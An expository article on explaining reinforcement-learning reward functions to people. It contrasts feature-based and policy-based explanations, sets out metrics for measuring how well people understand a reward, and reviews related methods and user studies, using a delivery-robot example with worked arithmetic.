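# Feature-based and policy-based explanations of reward functions

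## Reward functions and the two ways to explain them

A reward function assigns a number to each state or action of an artificial agent, and the agent plans or trains to accumulate as much of that number as it can. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, this function alone defines success. People who teach such an agent, check it or work beside it therefore have a practical interest in knowing what the function rewards. Feature-based explanations list what the function counts and how much each item counts, while policy-based explanations show the behaviour that the function leads to and let people infer what it rewards.

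### The basic terms, with a delivery robot

Researchers usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. A state is the situation the agent is in at one moment, and an action is something it can do there. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A trajectory is one sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

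For example, a robot might carry a parcel across a neighbourhood laid out as a grid. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are moves to adjoining cells. Its reward is +20 for delivering the parcel, −1 for each step, −2 for each lawn cell it crosses and −6 for each cell next to a person. Three routes lead to the door, each starting with a different move. Route A takes 6 steps, 3 of them on lawn. Route B stays on the pavement and takes 10 steps. Route C takes 6 steps, 2 of them next to people.

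| Route | Delivery | Steps | Lawn cells | Cells next to a person | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 20 = 20 | 6 × −1 = −6 | 3 × −2 = −6 | 0 | 20 − 6 − 6 = 8 |
| B | 1 × 20 = 20 | 10 × −1 = −10 | 0 | 0 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| C | 1 × 20 = 20 | 6 × −1 = −6 | 0 | 2 × −6 = −12 | 20 − 6 − 12 = 2 |

The best policy takes the longer route along the pavement. Compared with route A, it loses 4 more points for extra steps but 6 fewer for walking on the lawn.

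The four quantities in the middle columns are the reward's features, meaning measurable properties that the reward depends on, and the numbers 20, −1, −2 and −6 are their weights. A reward that simply adds up features multiplied by weights is linear. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

R(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, w is the list of weights, and the dot means "multiply item by item and add". For the robot, w = (20, −1, −2, −6). A step onto an empty stretch of lawn has the features (0, 1, 1, 0) and so earns −1 − 2 = −3. A step onto pavement next to a person has (0, 1, 0, 1) and earns −7, and the final step to the door has (1, 1, 0, 0) and earns 19.

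Because a linear reward applies the same weights at every step, one can add up the features along a trajectory and weight them once at the end. Abbeel and Ng derive this for any policy π. Its expected total reward is E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)], where γ is the discount factor. The constant weights move outside the expectation, which leaves w · μ(π). The vector μ(π) holds the amount of each feature that the policy is expected to accumulate, and Abbeel and Ng call its entries feature expectations. Route A has μ = (1, 6, 3, 0), route B has (1, 10, 0, 0) and route C has (1, 6, 0, 2). A route's total reward depends only on these four numbers. The robot's totals are undiscounted sums because a delivery has an end, and Barto notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that γ can equal one for tasks that end.

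One more quantity recurs in the literature. The Q-value of an action is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s with action a.

At the robot's starting cell, each of the three first moves commits it to a different route, so their Q-values are 8, 10 and 2. The immediate reward for a first step onto the pavement is −1 whether that step begins the ten-step detour or the shorter route past people, so only their Q-values distinguish these two moves.

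### Why a person needs to see the reward

Choosing the weights is harder than the example suggests. Abbeel and Ng use motorway driving to illustrate this. A driver has to balance speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, and a slight preference for the middle lane, among other things. They write that they can drive competently but do not believe they could confidently specify a reward for driving well. In practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.

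The alternative is to infer the reward from people. Inverse reinforcement learning takes an expert's trajectories and looks for reward weights that would make those trajectories good. For large language models, developers instead train a reward model on people's choices between candidate outputs. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model as a neural network that maps an input and an output to a single score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the next step, in which developers optimise a policy to score highly on the reward model without letting it drift too far from the model they started with.

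An inferred reward can be wrong even when the agent performs well, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm shows. It finds weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until no choice of weights gives the expert an advantage of more than a small margin ε. The result is a policy, or a mixture of several, whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's. For any weights of bounded size, its total reward is then also within ε of the expert's. But this guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as a reason to stop looking for the true weights and settle for matching behaviour. That is reasonable if the agent will only ever do the demonstrated task in the demonstrated place, but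 less so if a person has to teach it something further.

Suppose the delivery robot has been learning from a resident and now crosses the lawn. Either of two mistakes would produce this. If it has inferred −1 per lawn cell instead of −2, route A totals 20 − 6 − 3 = 11 and beats route B's 10. If it has the correct lawn weight but has inferred −2 per step, route A totals 20 − 12 − 6 = 2 and beats route B's 0. If the resident sees only the crossing and objects to it, the robot must guess which weight to change, whereas seeing the weights would let the resident correct the wrong one.

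Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah (2021) give this motive in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*. In value alignment, as they use the term, an agent tries to infer a person's reward function through interaction so that it can help with the person's tasks. A person who can see the gaps in what the agent has inferred will teach it faster and better. They named this idea in a later paper, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), and Sanneman's MIT doctoral thesis of the same year develops it as a two-way process. The person teaches, the agent infers a reward and explains what it has inferred, and the person uses the explanation to decide what to teach next. This is a fairly narrow reading of "alignment". The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) finds definitions in the field diverse and often shallow. It places Sanneman and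 Shah among those who treat alignment as coordinating objective functions, a view it traces to 2016 work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested whether the return channel helps in practice, using a computer game with 135 participants. Each participant commanded three robot scouts looking for a safe path across a partly hidden map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts had to balance four goals (saving time, investigating bombs, exploring tiles and collecting resources), and only the participant knew the correct weights. In each round the scouts proposed moves, the participant accepted or rejected them, and the scouts revised their estimate of the weights. One group of 45 saw only the proposals. A second group also read one sentence on what each proposal was good for. The third group read that sentence,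 the proposal's drawbacks, and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing.

The scouts learned more from people who received explanations. Yuan and colleagues compared the scouts' estimates with the true weights using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings of the goals match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.2 with bare proposals, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones, though the two explanation groups did not differ reliably from each other. Participants also estimated the weights the scouts were using. Those who saw only proposals did not improve at this during the game, while both explanation groups did, and those who saw full explanations were the most accurate. Trust in the scouts did not differ between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination.

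The experiment is good evidence for closing the loop, but weaker evidence against explaining through behaviour. The proposals were whatever the scouts planned next, on a map that neither side could fully see, and nobody had selected them for what they might reveal about the weights. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) designed a robot that learns from multiple-choice questions and picks questions that also show the person what it has learned. In their example, a robot clearing dishes has learned to stack them but not how high to carry them, so it can choose a question that lets the person indicate the height while showing that it already knows to stack. Explanations can also help people test an agent. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), a tester queries an agent about its learned reward and marks each explanation as passing or failing, and the failures guide the correction.

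### The 2021 division

There are many ways to explain a reward function, and before 2021 researchers had mostly developed them separately. Sanneman and Shah's 2021 paper sorts them by the kind of information they give a person. Information in "feature space" is about the reward's features and weights, while information in "policy space" is about what an agent with that reward does. Each family has three techniques.

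The most direct feature-based technique is to give the full reward by listing every feature with its weight. For the delivery robot, that means four weights. A feature subset shows only some of them, such as the weights for delivery and for people. An abstraction groups several features into one concept with one weight. For example, lawn cells and cells next to people might become "places to avoid".

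The simplest policy-based technique is to show trajectories, for example by drawing route B on a map. A policy summary shows what the agent does in a few states where the choice of action matters a lot. Reward decomposition splits the expected total reward for an action into the contributions of different reward components. For example, the robot's first move towards the lawn is split into +20 for delivery, −6 for steps and −6 for grass.

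Decomposition fits slightly awkwardly in this family because it names the features. But it reports how much of each feature's reward the agent expects to collect under its policy, not the weights. The −6 for grass could come from three cells at −2 or six cells at −1, so a reader has to know the number of cells to work out the weight. Trajectories and summaries require a longer inference. A person who watches the robot take the pavement and tries to infer its reward faces the same problem as an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, but with fewer examples and without a computer. The person also has to assume that the robot is good at pursuing its reward, since a clumsy policy is a poor guide to the reward.

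Sanneman and Shah restrict the scheme to linear rewards, which gives "the weight of a feature" a fixed meaning. One more lawn cell costs the robot 2 points regardless of anything else. If grass mattered only after rain, no single weight could describe its effect. A designer can often get round this by defining a new feature, "wet lawn", with its own weight, so the linear form covers more cases than it seems to, though the list of features gets longer. Learned reward models are harder to explain this way. In the common architecture that *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes, the final step is also linear. The network turns the prompt and response into a long vector and multiplies it by a vector of weights to get the score, which is formally w · φ again. But the features come from training and have no names, so a reader would learn nothing from seeing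 the weights.

Sanneman and Shah expected the better family of explanation to depend on how complex the setting is. The case for stating features and weights is strongest when there are few features and people already have words for them. A list of forty weights is still complete, but a person has to keep them all in mind and combine them to predict anything. Showing behaviour works better when the features are numerous or obscure, since anyone can see that a robot keeps off the grass without being told how it represents grass. It loses this advantage when the behaviour is long and varied, or when many different rewards would have led to it. The 2021 paper stated such expectations as hypotheses and proposed ways to measure what a person has understood. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports the human experiments that followed.

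### How other classifications cut the field

Most taxonomies of explainable reinforcement learning classify explanations of agents. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) sort 49 papers by the part of the agent each one explains. Feature-importance methods identify what in the current state led to a single action. "Learning process and MDP" methods trace behaviour to past experience or to components of the decision process, such as the reward. Policy-level methods describe long-term behaviour. Sanneman and Shah instead classify only explanations of the reward, by how the information reaches the person.

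"Feature importance" in Milani and colleagues' sense concerns the inputs to a decision. The shared vocabulary makes it easy to confuse with a feature's weight in the reward, but a feature can dominate a decision without appearing in the reward at all. For example, if a shut gate on the pavement forces the delivery robot to change its route, the gate is the most important feature of that state even though its weight in the reward is zero.

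Taxonomies classify reward decomposition differently, depending on the question they are built to answer. Sanneman and Shah count it as policy-based. Milani and colleagues put it under learning process and MDP, separate from policy summaries, which they treat as policy-level. Qing and colleagues, who criticise that taxonomy for overlapping categories, put decomposition in a separate "reward-explaining" class, along with methods that build an understandable reward from the outset. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. It places decomposition under single actions and does not treat the reward as a separate target of explanation. Saulières also notes that the field has no agreed taxonomy.

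The absence of the reward as a target reflects a focus on policies. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) noted this focus in earlier interpretability research on reinforcement learning. In 2024, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner and colleagues) still presented its method as the first principled attempt to explain a reward function by counterfactuals, which show how a changed course of action would have changed the reward. Others had already used counterfactuals to explain policies. Tests with people were even rarer. For every reward-explaining method in their table, Qing and colleagues list only two kinds of evaluation: the agent's performance and a descriptive case study by the method's inventors. They doubt that people without a background in reinforcement learning would find such rewards easy to follow.

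## What counts as understanding a reward, and how it is measured

Comparing explanations requires deciding what a person should be able to do after receiving one. Listing what a robot's reward contains and predicting which route the robot will take are different kinds of understanding, and a person can have either without the other. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* describes how each study before 2021 made its own choice. In some studies participants rated how helpful or intelligent a robot seemed, while in others they predicted an agent's next action or picked out its best trajectory. A helpfulness rating records whether people liked an explanation, which is weak evidence that they could use it. Sanneman and Shah proposed giving every participant the same four tests, two about features and two about behaviour.

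### The two feature tests

In the free-response test, researchers ask how the robot makes its decisions. They code the answer into a set of features, F, and a set of pairwise rankings, W, such as "people matter more than lawn". In the feature sub-selection test, the participant gets a list that mixes real features with decoys, ticks the relevant ones and weights them. Both tests use the same score, the overlap between the person's answer (H) and the robot's reward (R) divided by everything that appears in either:

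score = |(F_H ∪ W_H) ∩ (F_R ∪ W_R)| / |(F_H ∪ W_H) ∪ (F_R ∪ W_R)|.

Suppose a participant, Ines, has watched the delivery robot. She writes that it cares most about delivering the parcel, then about keeping away from people, then about saving steps. She has identified three of the four features and three of the six pairwise rankings, with no errors, so she scores 6/10 = 0.6. Given the list of features, she also ticks the lawn and sets the weights at 20 for delivery, −6 for people, −2 for steps and −1 for lawn. The true weights for steps and lawn are −1 and −2, so she has ranked those two in the wrong order. She now has all four features and five correct rankings, but the wrong ranking adds an item to the union, so her score is 9/11 = 0.82.

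False features lower the score more than missing ones do. If Ines had ticked "parked cars" instead of the lawn, she would have added one false feature and three false rankings, and scored 6/14 = 0.43.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used a simpler version that keeps only the rankings:

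feature ranking = |W_H ∩ W_GT| / |W_H ∪ W_GT|,

where GT stands for the ground-truth reward. Ines scores 5/7 = 0.71. For comparison, someone who put the four features in random order would average about 0.37. The score takes no account of how far apart the weights are. It also ranks features by importance, so it can miss a wrong sign: a participant who thought the robot sought people out, at +6 per cell, could still get full marks.

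### The two behaviour tests

Preference elicitation offers the participant several trajectories and asks which is best. An algorithm chooses the questions that should yield the most information, and the score is the share of questions that the participant answers as the robot's reward would. In the best-demonstration test the participant draws the trajectory that she believes is optimal. The 2021 paper scores it as

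BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / R(ξ*),

where R is the total under the true reward, ξ* is the best trajectory and ξᴴ is the participant's. The difference in the numerator is her regret, the reward that her choice gives up.

Under Ines's weights, the three routes total 5 for A (across the lawn), 0 for B (the pavement) and −4 for C (past people). The true totals are 8, 10 and 2. When she compares the routes in pairs, she correctly ranks A and B above C but wrongly ranks A above B, so she scores 2/3 = 0.67. When she is asked for the best route, she draws A, whose true total is 2 less than B's, so she scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

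Sanneman and Shah then add the two feature test scores to get a composite F, add the two behaviour test scores to get P, and define C = F + P. Ines has F = 1.42 and P = 1.47, so C is about 2.9 out of 4. Sanneman and Shah weight the four tests equally because all the scores are normalised, but a common scale does not make the tests equally hard or equally easy to guess.

### Why the demonstration score changed

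The 2021 demonstration formula simplifies to R(ξᴴ)/R(ξ*), the participant's total divided by the best total. This works only when the best total is positive. Without the delivery reward, the robot's three routes would total −12, −10 and −18. B, still the best route, scores 1, but A scores 1.2 and C, the worst, scores 1.8. If a delivery is worth 10, route B totals zero and the score is undefined. When the totals are large and positive, a mistake may barely lower the score. If a delivery is worth 100, drawing route A scores 88/90 ≈ 0.98, although Ines has made the same mistake.

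Sanneman and colleagues divide instead by the gap between the best trajectory and the worst one, ξ⁻:

BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻)).

Ines now scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 whatever a delivery is worth. The experiment needed a score like this because its grid squares carried rewards between −1 and +1, so a path could easily total zero or less.

Scores from different tasks are hard to compare even with the better formula, because the worst trajectory sets the scale. If the task allowed the robot to circle among pedestrians until its total fell to −90, Ines's route would score 1 − 2/100 = 0.98.

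### Feature alignment and policy alignment

Another imagined participant, Omar, makes a different mistake. He thinks the reward function penalizes each lawn cell (−6) more than each cell next to a person (−4). Under his weights, the routes total −4, 10 and 6.

| | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pair of features | steps and lawn | people and lawn |
| Feature ranking | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise route comparisons | 0.67 | 0.67 |
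| Route drawn | A | B |
| Best demonstration (2024 formula) | 0.75 | 1 |

Omar draws the perfect route despite a mistaken belief about people that most would find alarming in a robot. The mistake doesn't affect his route because the pavement avoids both people and grass.

Sanneman tested with human participants whether scores separate along these lines, and published the validation with Shah in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (2023). They ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations among many scores. It found two factors. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's, and policy alignment is how similar their policies are. Each score has a "loading" on a factor, which measures how closely the two go together. Sanneman and colleagues report that the behaviour-based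 scores had weaker loadings than the feature-based ones. They think this is because a participant in a behaviour test must also work out the best plan, and can fail at that even if they understand the reward.

The result is a good reason to report the two kinds of score separately. The factor analysis sorted people's scores, not explanations, so it doesn't support the 2021 division of explanations, even though the labels match. It also doesn't show whether feature-based explanations mainly improve feature scores, or whether either family of explanations works better. Part of the split could come from the test formats. Scores on two tests that both involve ranking features will tend to correlate, as will scores on two that both involve planning a route.

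The same metrics can measure how close a robot's reward is to a person's after the robot has learned from that person, or how close a person's understanding is to the robot's reward after an explanation.

### Marking the reward by a person's preferences

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed a behaviour-side measure for the first of these purposes. Preference elicitation takes the reward as correct and marks the person's answers, whereas their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient takes the person's preferences as correct and marks the reward. A person ranks some trajectories, a program ranks the same trajectories by their expected total reward, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

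σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q counts the pairs they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ counts those tied only in the person's. This measure is Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that equals −1 when the two rankings are opposite. Without ties, it is twice the share of agreeing pairs, minus one, so Ines's two agreeing pairs out of three would give 0.33.

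Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this measure with a car. A safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected total of 9 − 5 = 4, so this reward ranks the gamble above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

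The coefficient depends only on how a reward orders behaviour, so changes to the reward that preserve the order don't affect it. Two such changes are multiplying every weight by a positive number and potential-based shaping, a common way to speed up training. Shaping assigns each state a potential and adds the change in potential to the reward at each step. For example, a designer might give the delivery robot +1 for each cell it moves closer to the door and −1 for each cell it moves away. If the door is six cells from the start, every complete route gains 6, and the totals rise from 8, 10 and 2 to 14, 16 and 8. Muslimani and colleagues prove the general result for tasks without an end point. The intermediate potentials cancel and only the starting state's remains, so shaping preserves the order if the compared trajectories share the same distribution of starting states.

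On the feature tests, a participant would lose marks for leaving out the shaped reward's fifth feature, progress towards the door, even if she could predict every route. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) warns of the same problem when researchers compare learned rewards, since the distance between two sets of parameters is a poor guide to how differently the rewards work. A person needs to know about the fifth feature to edit the reward, but not to share a pavement with the robot.

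The coefficient's reliability depends on the trajectories used to compute it. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, and in their small test environment, 12 trajectories gave results that correlated highly with those from 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) applied the coefficient to a racing game and found that it reliably predicted which trained agents people would prefer only when the set of preferences was large enough. Its main experiments gathered at most 40 preferences, which was probably too few. A full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs, more than those 40 preferences, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

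Muslimani and colleagues also tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners. The environment was a 4 × 4 grid with food and water in the corners, where an agent should spend as little time hungry as possible but cannot eat while thirsty. Participants studied a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, and then chose between pairs of reward functions. They saw only the reward functions in one condition, the functions and their coefficients in a second, and the functions, their coefficients, and a plot of where the rankings differed in a third.

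Participants picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and the plot. Workload on a seven-point scale fell from 3.19 with the reward functions alone to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the coefficient and the plot. One participant said that without these aids it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

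### Tests that match the explanation

The practitioners' result is weaker as evidence of understanding. The "expert" was a formula that ranked trajectories by how long the agent went without hunger, and the researchers judged the trained agents by the same quantity. A participant with the coefficients could do well by choosing the higher number. In the plain condition, the same person had to work out from a set of weights what an agent would learn to do. Ten of the 11 said one of the conditions with the coefficient best improved their understanding of the reward functions, but this was not tested. The study shows that the coefficient helps people choose a reward, as intended.

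In comparisons between feature-based and policy-based explanations, a high score on a test that matches the explanation's format may also mean only that the participant remembered what was on the screen. Someone who has just read "people −6, lawn −2" can rank those two features from memory, and someone who has just watched the robot take route B can draw route B. Crossed tests are more demanding because the participant has to plan a route after reading the weights, or infer the weights after watching routes. The 2021 suite gives everyone all four tests, so it collects both matched and crossed scores. The overall composite C adds them together, which hides any advantage an explanation gained from its format.

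Some evidence suggests that even layout can matter. Sanneman and colleagues explained rewards with heat maps of varying accuracy in two experiments, each with 45 participants in the analysis. In the first, the heat map covered the same grid in which participants then drew their path. Demonstration scores fell as the maps became less accurate, with correlations of −0.68 and −0.63 for the two rewards tested. In the second, the heat map covered a chart of colours, and participants had to apply its values to a separate grid of coloured samples. The researchers found no reliable relationship between accuracy and demonstration scores in this experiment. Feature-ranking scores still fell as accuracy dropped, but the correlations were weaker than in the first.

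Both experiments used the same kind of explanation, so the extra step of translation is a plausible cause, but not the only one. The colours were probably harder to tell apart than squares in a grid, and some participants found the best path by luck even when they learned nothing from the heat map. Demonstration tests with few options are generally vulnerable to guessing. Under the 2024 formula, choosing among the delivery robot's three routes at random would average 0.58, compared with 0.37 for ranking its features at random.

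Testing people on a new map prevents simple copying. If roadworks lengthen the pavement detour from 10 steps to 16, route B totals 4 and the lawn route becomes the best at 8. A participant who copies the old pavement route scores 0.33. But the new map also reverses the results for Ines and Omar. Ines draws the lawn route and scores 1. Omar, who overestimates the penalty for grass, sends the robot past people and scores 0. Neither has changed their mind about the reward, so a demonstration test needs several maps, chosen so that different mistakes about the weights lead to different routes.

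## Showing the features and weights, in full or in part

### The full reward

The delivery robot's full reward has four weights: delivery 20, steps −1, lawn −2 and people −6. The reader also needs definitions, such as whether a cell that touches a person's cell only at the corner counts as "next to" it. Together, the weights and definitions fully specify the reward, so anyone with a map can work out the total for any route, including routes the robot has never taken, and can check what would happen if the lawn weight were −3 instead of −2.

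*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* calls this possibly the most direct and complete way to explain a reward, but warns that people may not be able to use it. One obstacle is the number of features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a paper on explaining classifiers, argues that people can't reasonably be expected to understand a prediction that depends on hundreds of features, even if they can inspect every weight. The number of trade-offs also grows faster than the number of features, from 6 pairs to compare with four features to 780 with forty. In Sanneman and Shah's later experiments, rewards with more features were associated with higher workload, although *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* still found the full reward effective.

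The features may also mean nothing to people, as often happens when a neural network has learned them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore separate the features a model uses from the terms they use to explain it. A text classifier might work on long lists of numbers that encode words, while the explanation refers only to which words are present. Some behaviour can't be explained well in such terms. If an image classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", highlighting patches of the image cannot explain why, because the cue is the tint of the whole picture.

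Even a reader who understands every weight may not know what the robot will do, because they still have to search for the best route themselves. With three routes, they can find it by computing three sums. But if the door is ten cells east and ten cells north of the robot, there are 184,756 shortest routes alone, and the best route may be a longer one. Showing only some of the features gives people less to remember, but it does not make obscure features clearer, and it makes the best route harder to find if a hidden feature affects it.

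### Prototypes with feature subsets

Sanneman and Shah cite two methods for choosing which features to show. Both come from classification, and neither had been applied to rewards.

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) describes each cluster in a dataset by a prototype and a subset of features. The prototype is a real item from the data that represents the cluster well, and the subset contains the features that matter for membership. In a collection of recipes, one cluster had "Generic Chili Recipe" as its prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as its subset, while the other ingredients could vary. Kim and colleagues argue that a short list of features is not necessarily easy to interpret, so they add the prototype as a concrete example.

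Their model describes a process that could have generated the data. For each cluster, the process picks a prototype at random from the dataset and switches each feature on with probability q. It then draws the probabilities of the feature's possible values from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. The parameter for value v is

g(v) = λ(1 + c · 1[the feature is on and v is the prototype's value]),

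where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In an illustration with cartoon faces, Kim and colleagues set λ to 1 and c to 50. Suppose there are three possible colours. If colour is switched on, the prototype's colour gets a parameter of 51 and the other two get 1 each, so on average 51/53, or 96%, of the cluster has the prototype's colour. If colour is off, each colour has an expected share of one third. To fit the model, an algorithm repeatedly resamples the cluster assignments, the prototypes and the switches, each in light of the others.

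Kim and colleagues tested the prototypes with 24 people. Each person matched each of 16 recipes, described only by its ingredients, to one of several clusters. They were right 85.9% of the time when they saw a prototype for each cluster, and 71.3% of the time when they saw a list of each cluster's top ingredients from latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard clustering model. The lists were as long as the prototypes, and people took about as long to answer with either. The participants saw each prototype without its feature subset, so the result supports explaining by example but does not test whether marking the important features helps.

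To use this method on a reward, a designer would first have to decide what to cluster, since a reward has no categories. Routes are an obvious choice, but then the prototype is a piece of behaviour, so the explanation is partly policy-based. The feature subset needs a larger change, because it marks what is typical of a cluster rather than what affects the reward. On handwritten digits, the method marked areas without ink, because a blank patch on the left helps to tell a 7 from a 9. But in a linear reward, a feature with value zero adds nothing. A cluster of pavement routes might have "no lawn" and "no people" as its subset, which describes the routes accurately but leaves out the penalties for lawn and people. The designer would need to cluster routes by each feature's contribution to the total and also show the weights.

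Another difficulty is that an item can draw its features from several prototypes. *Bayesian Patchworks* (2018), which presents a later case-based model, notes that the proportions drawn from each prototype have no direct interpretation because the prototypes are not fixed. Kim and colleagues' model can avoid this problem if its settings favour one prototype per item.

### Selecting explanations under a budget

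Ribeiro and colleagues start with a tool called LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. For text, LIME deletes random words from a document and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more influence to versions closer to the original. The model can use at most K words, which LIME picks with lasso, a regression method that pushes most weights to zero. LIME then refits the weights of the chosen words.

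There is also a budget B, the number of explained documents a person is willing to look at. To choose them, Ribeiro and colleagues build a table W with a row for each document and a column for each word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute weight of word j in the explanation of document i. The importance of a word is

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ),

which is high for words that explain many documents. The coverage of a set of documents V is

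c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ · 1[Wᵢⱼ > 0 for at least one document i in V].

Each word counts once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it, so a near-duplicate adds almost no coverage. Finding the set with the highest coverage is impractical for large collections, so a greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the document that raises coverage the most. A document never adds more coverage to a set than to any of its subsets. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

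Ribeiro and colleagues found that partial explanations like these helped people notice features a model should not use. They deliberately trained an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. In another experiment, people with no machine-learning training deleted words that seemed irrelevant from a text classifier. After three rounds averaging 3.6 minutes each, the classifier generalised much better to new web pages. Checking a robot's reward function for features that should not be there is a similar task, though these participants never had to work out a plan.

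Sanneman and Shah intended to use a similar approach in their own experiment. A linear reward does not need LIME's approximation, because each route's total already splits exactly into contributions from its features. In the delivery example, the rows of W become routes and the entries become absolute contributions:

| Route | Delivery | Steps | Lawn | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (across the lawn) | 20 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
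| B (pavement) | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C (past people) | 20 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Importance (square root of column sum) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

With a budget of two routes, the greedy algorithm picks C, whose coverage is 15.9, and then A, which adds the lawn. Together they cover all four features, but neither is the route the robot takes.

The budget is also still a number of routes, not features. A designer who wants to show two features could take the two with the highest importance, which are delivery and steps. With only these, routes A and C total 14 and route B totals 10, so route B, which the robot chose, looks like the worst. The importance score favours features that contribute to every route, but the choice between routes depends on how they differ. All three deliver the parcel, so delivery doesn't help explain the choice. Favouring widely shared features is reasonable for a classifier,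 where a word that affects many predictions reveals a lot about the model.

### Explaining only what a person is missing

The choice of which parts of the reward to show can also depend on what the person already knows. In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes developed a method for a robot that knows the true reward and works with a person who may know only part of it. They assume that the person plans well, so a poor move is a sign that the person doesn't know some part of the reward.

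The robot computes the best policy for each subset of the reward's components. It compares the person's moves with these policies to estimate which components the person knows. It then simulates what the person will do next. For each missing component, it adds that component to the person's estimated reward, plans again, and scores the new behaviour under the true reward. The robot explains the component that improves the score the most. It can also keep working silently if an explanation is not worth the interruption.

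The published algorithm handles only rewards that arrive at the end of a task, but the same logic works for the delivery example. Suppose a human courier does the same job. A courier who does not know about the penalty for people values the three routes at 8, 10 and 14 and takes route C. One who does not know about the lawn penalty values them at 14, 10 and 2 and takes route A. The robot would tell each courier about the penalty they are missing, which is enough to make them switch to the pavement.

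Tabrez and colleagues tested the method with 26 university participants and a robot arm. Each participant and the robot filled a 6 × 6 board with coloured blocks, working at the same time from opposite sides. No row could repeat a colour, and no block could touch another of the same colour, even diagonally. If a participant picked up a block that would make the board impossible to finish, the robot interrupted before they placed it. In the control condition, it said only that the move would lead to failure. In the justification condition, it also said which rule the move would eventually break. Participants who made no such mistake formed a third group.

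Eight of the ten games in the control condition ended in failure, compared with two of ten in the justification condition (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). Participants who heard justifications rated the robot as more helpful than both other groups did. They also rated it as more intelligent than the uninterrupted group did, but not reliably more than the control group did. Several participants in the control group wrote that they had not trusted the warning because it came without a reason.

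This is good evidence that giving reasons helps, but weaker evidence that filling gaps in someone's knowledge of a reward does. All participants had already learned the rules and practised them on test puzzles, so they probably knew the relevant rule but had not seen that their move would lead to breaking it several turns later. The justification helped with planning, which a list of features and weights does not do. The experiment also had no condition in which the robot restated all the rules, so it does not show whether giving one well-chosen fact works better than giving the full reward.

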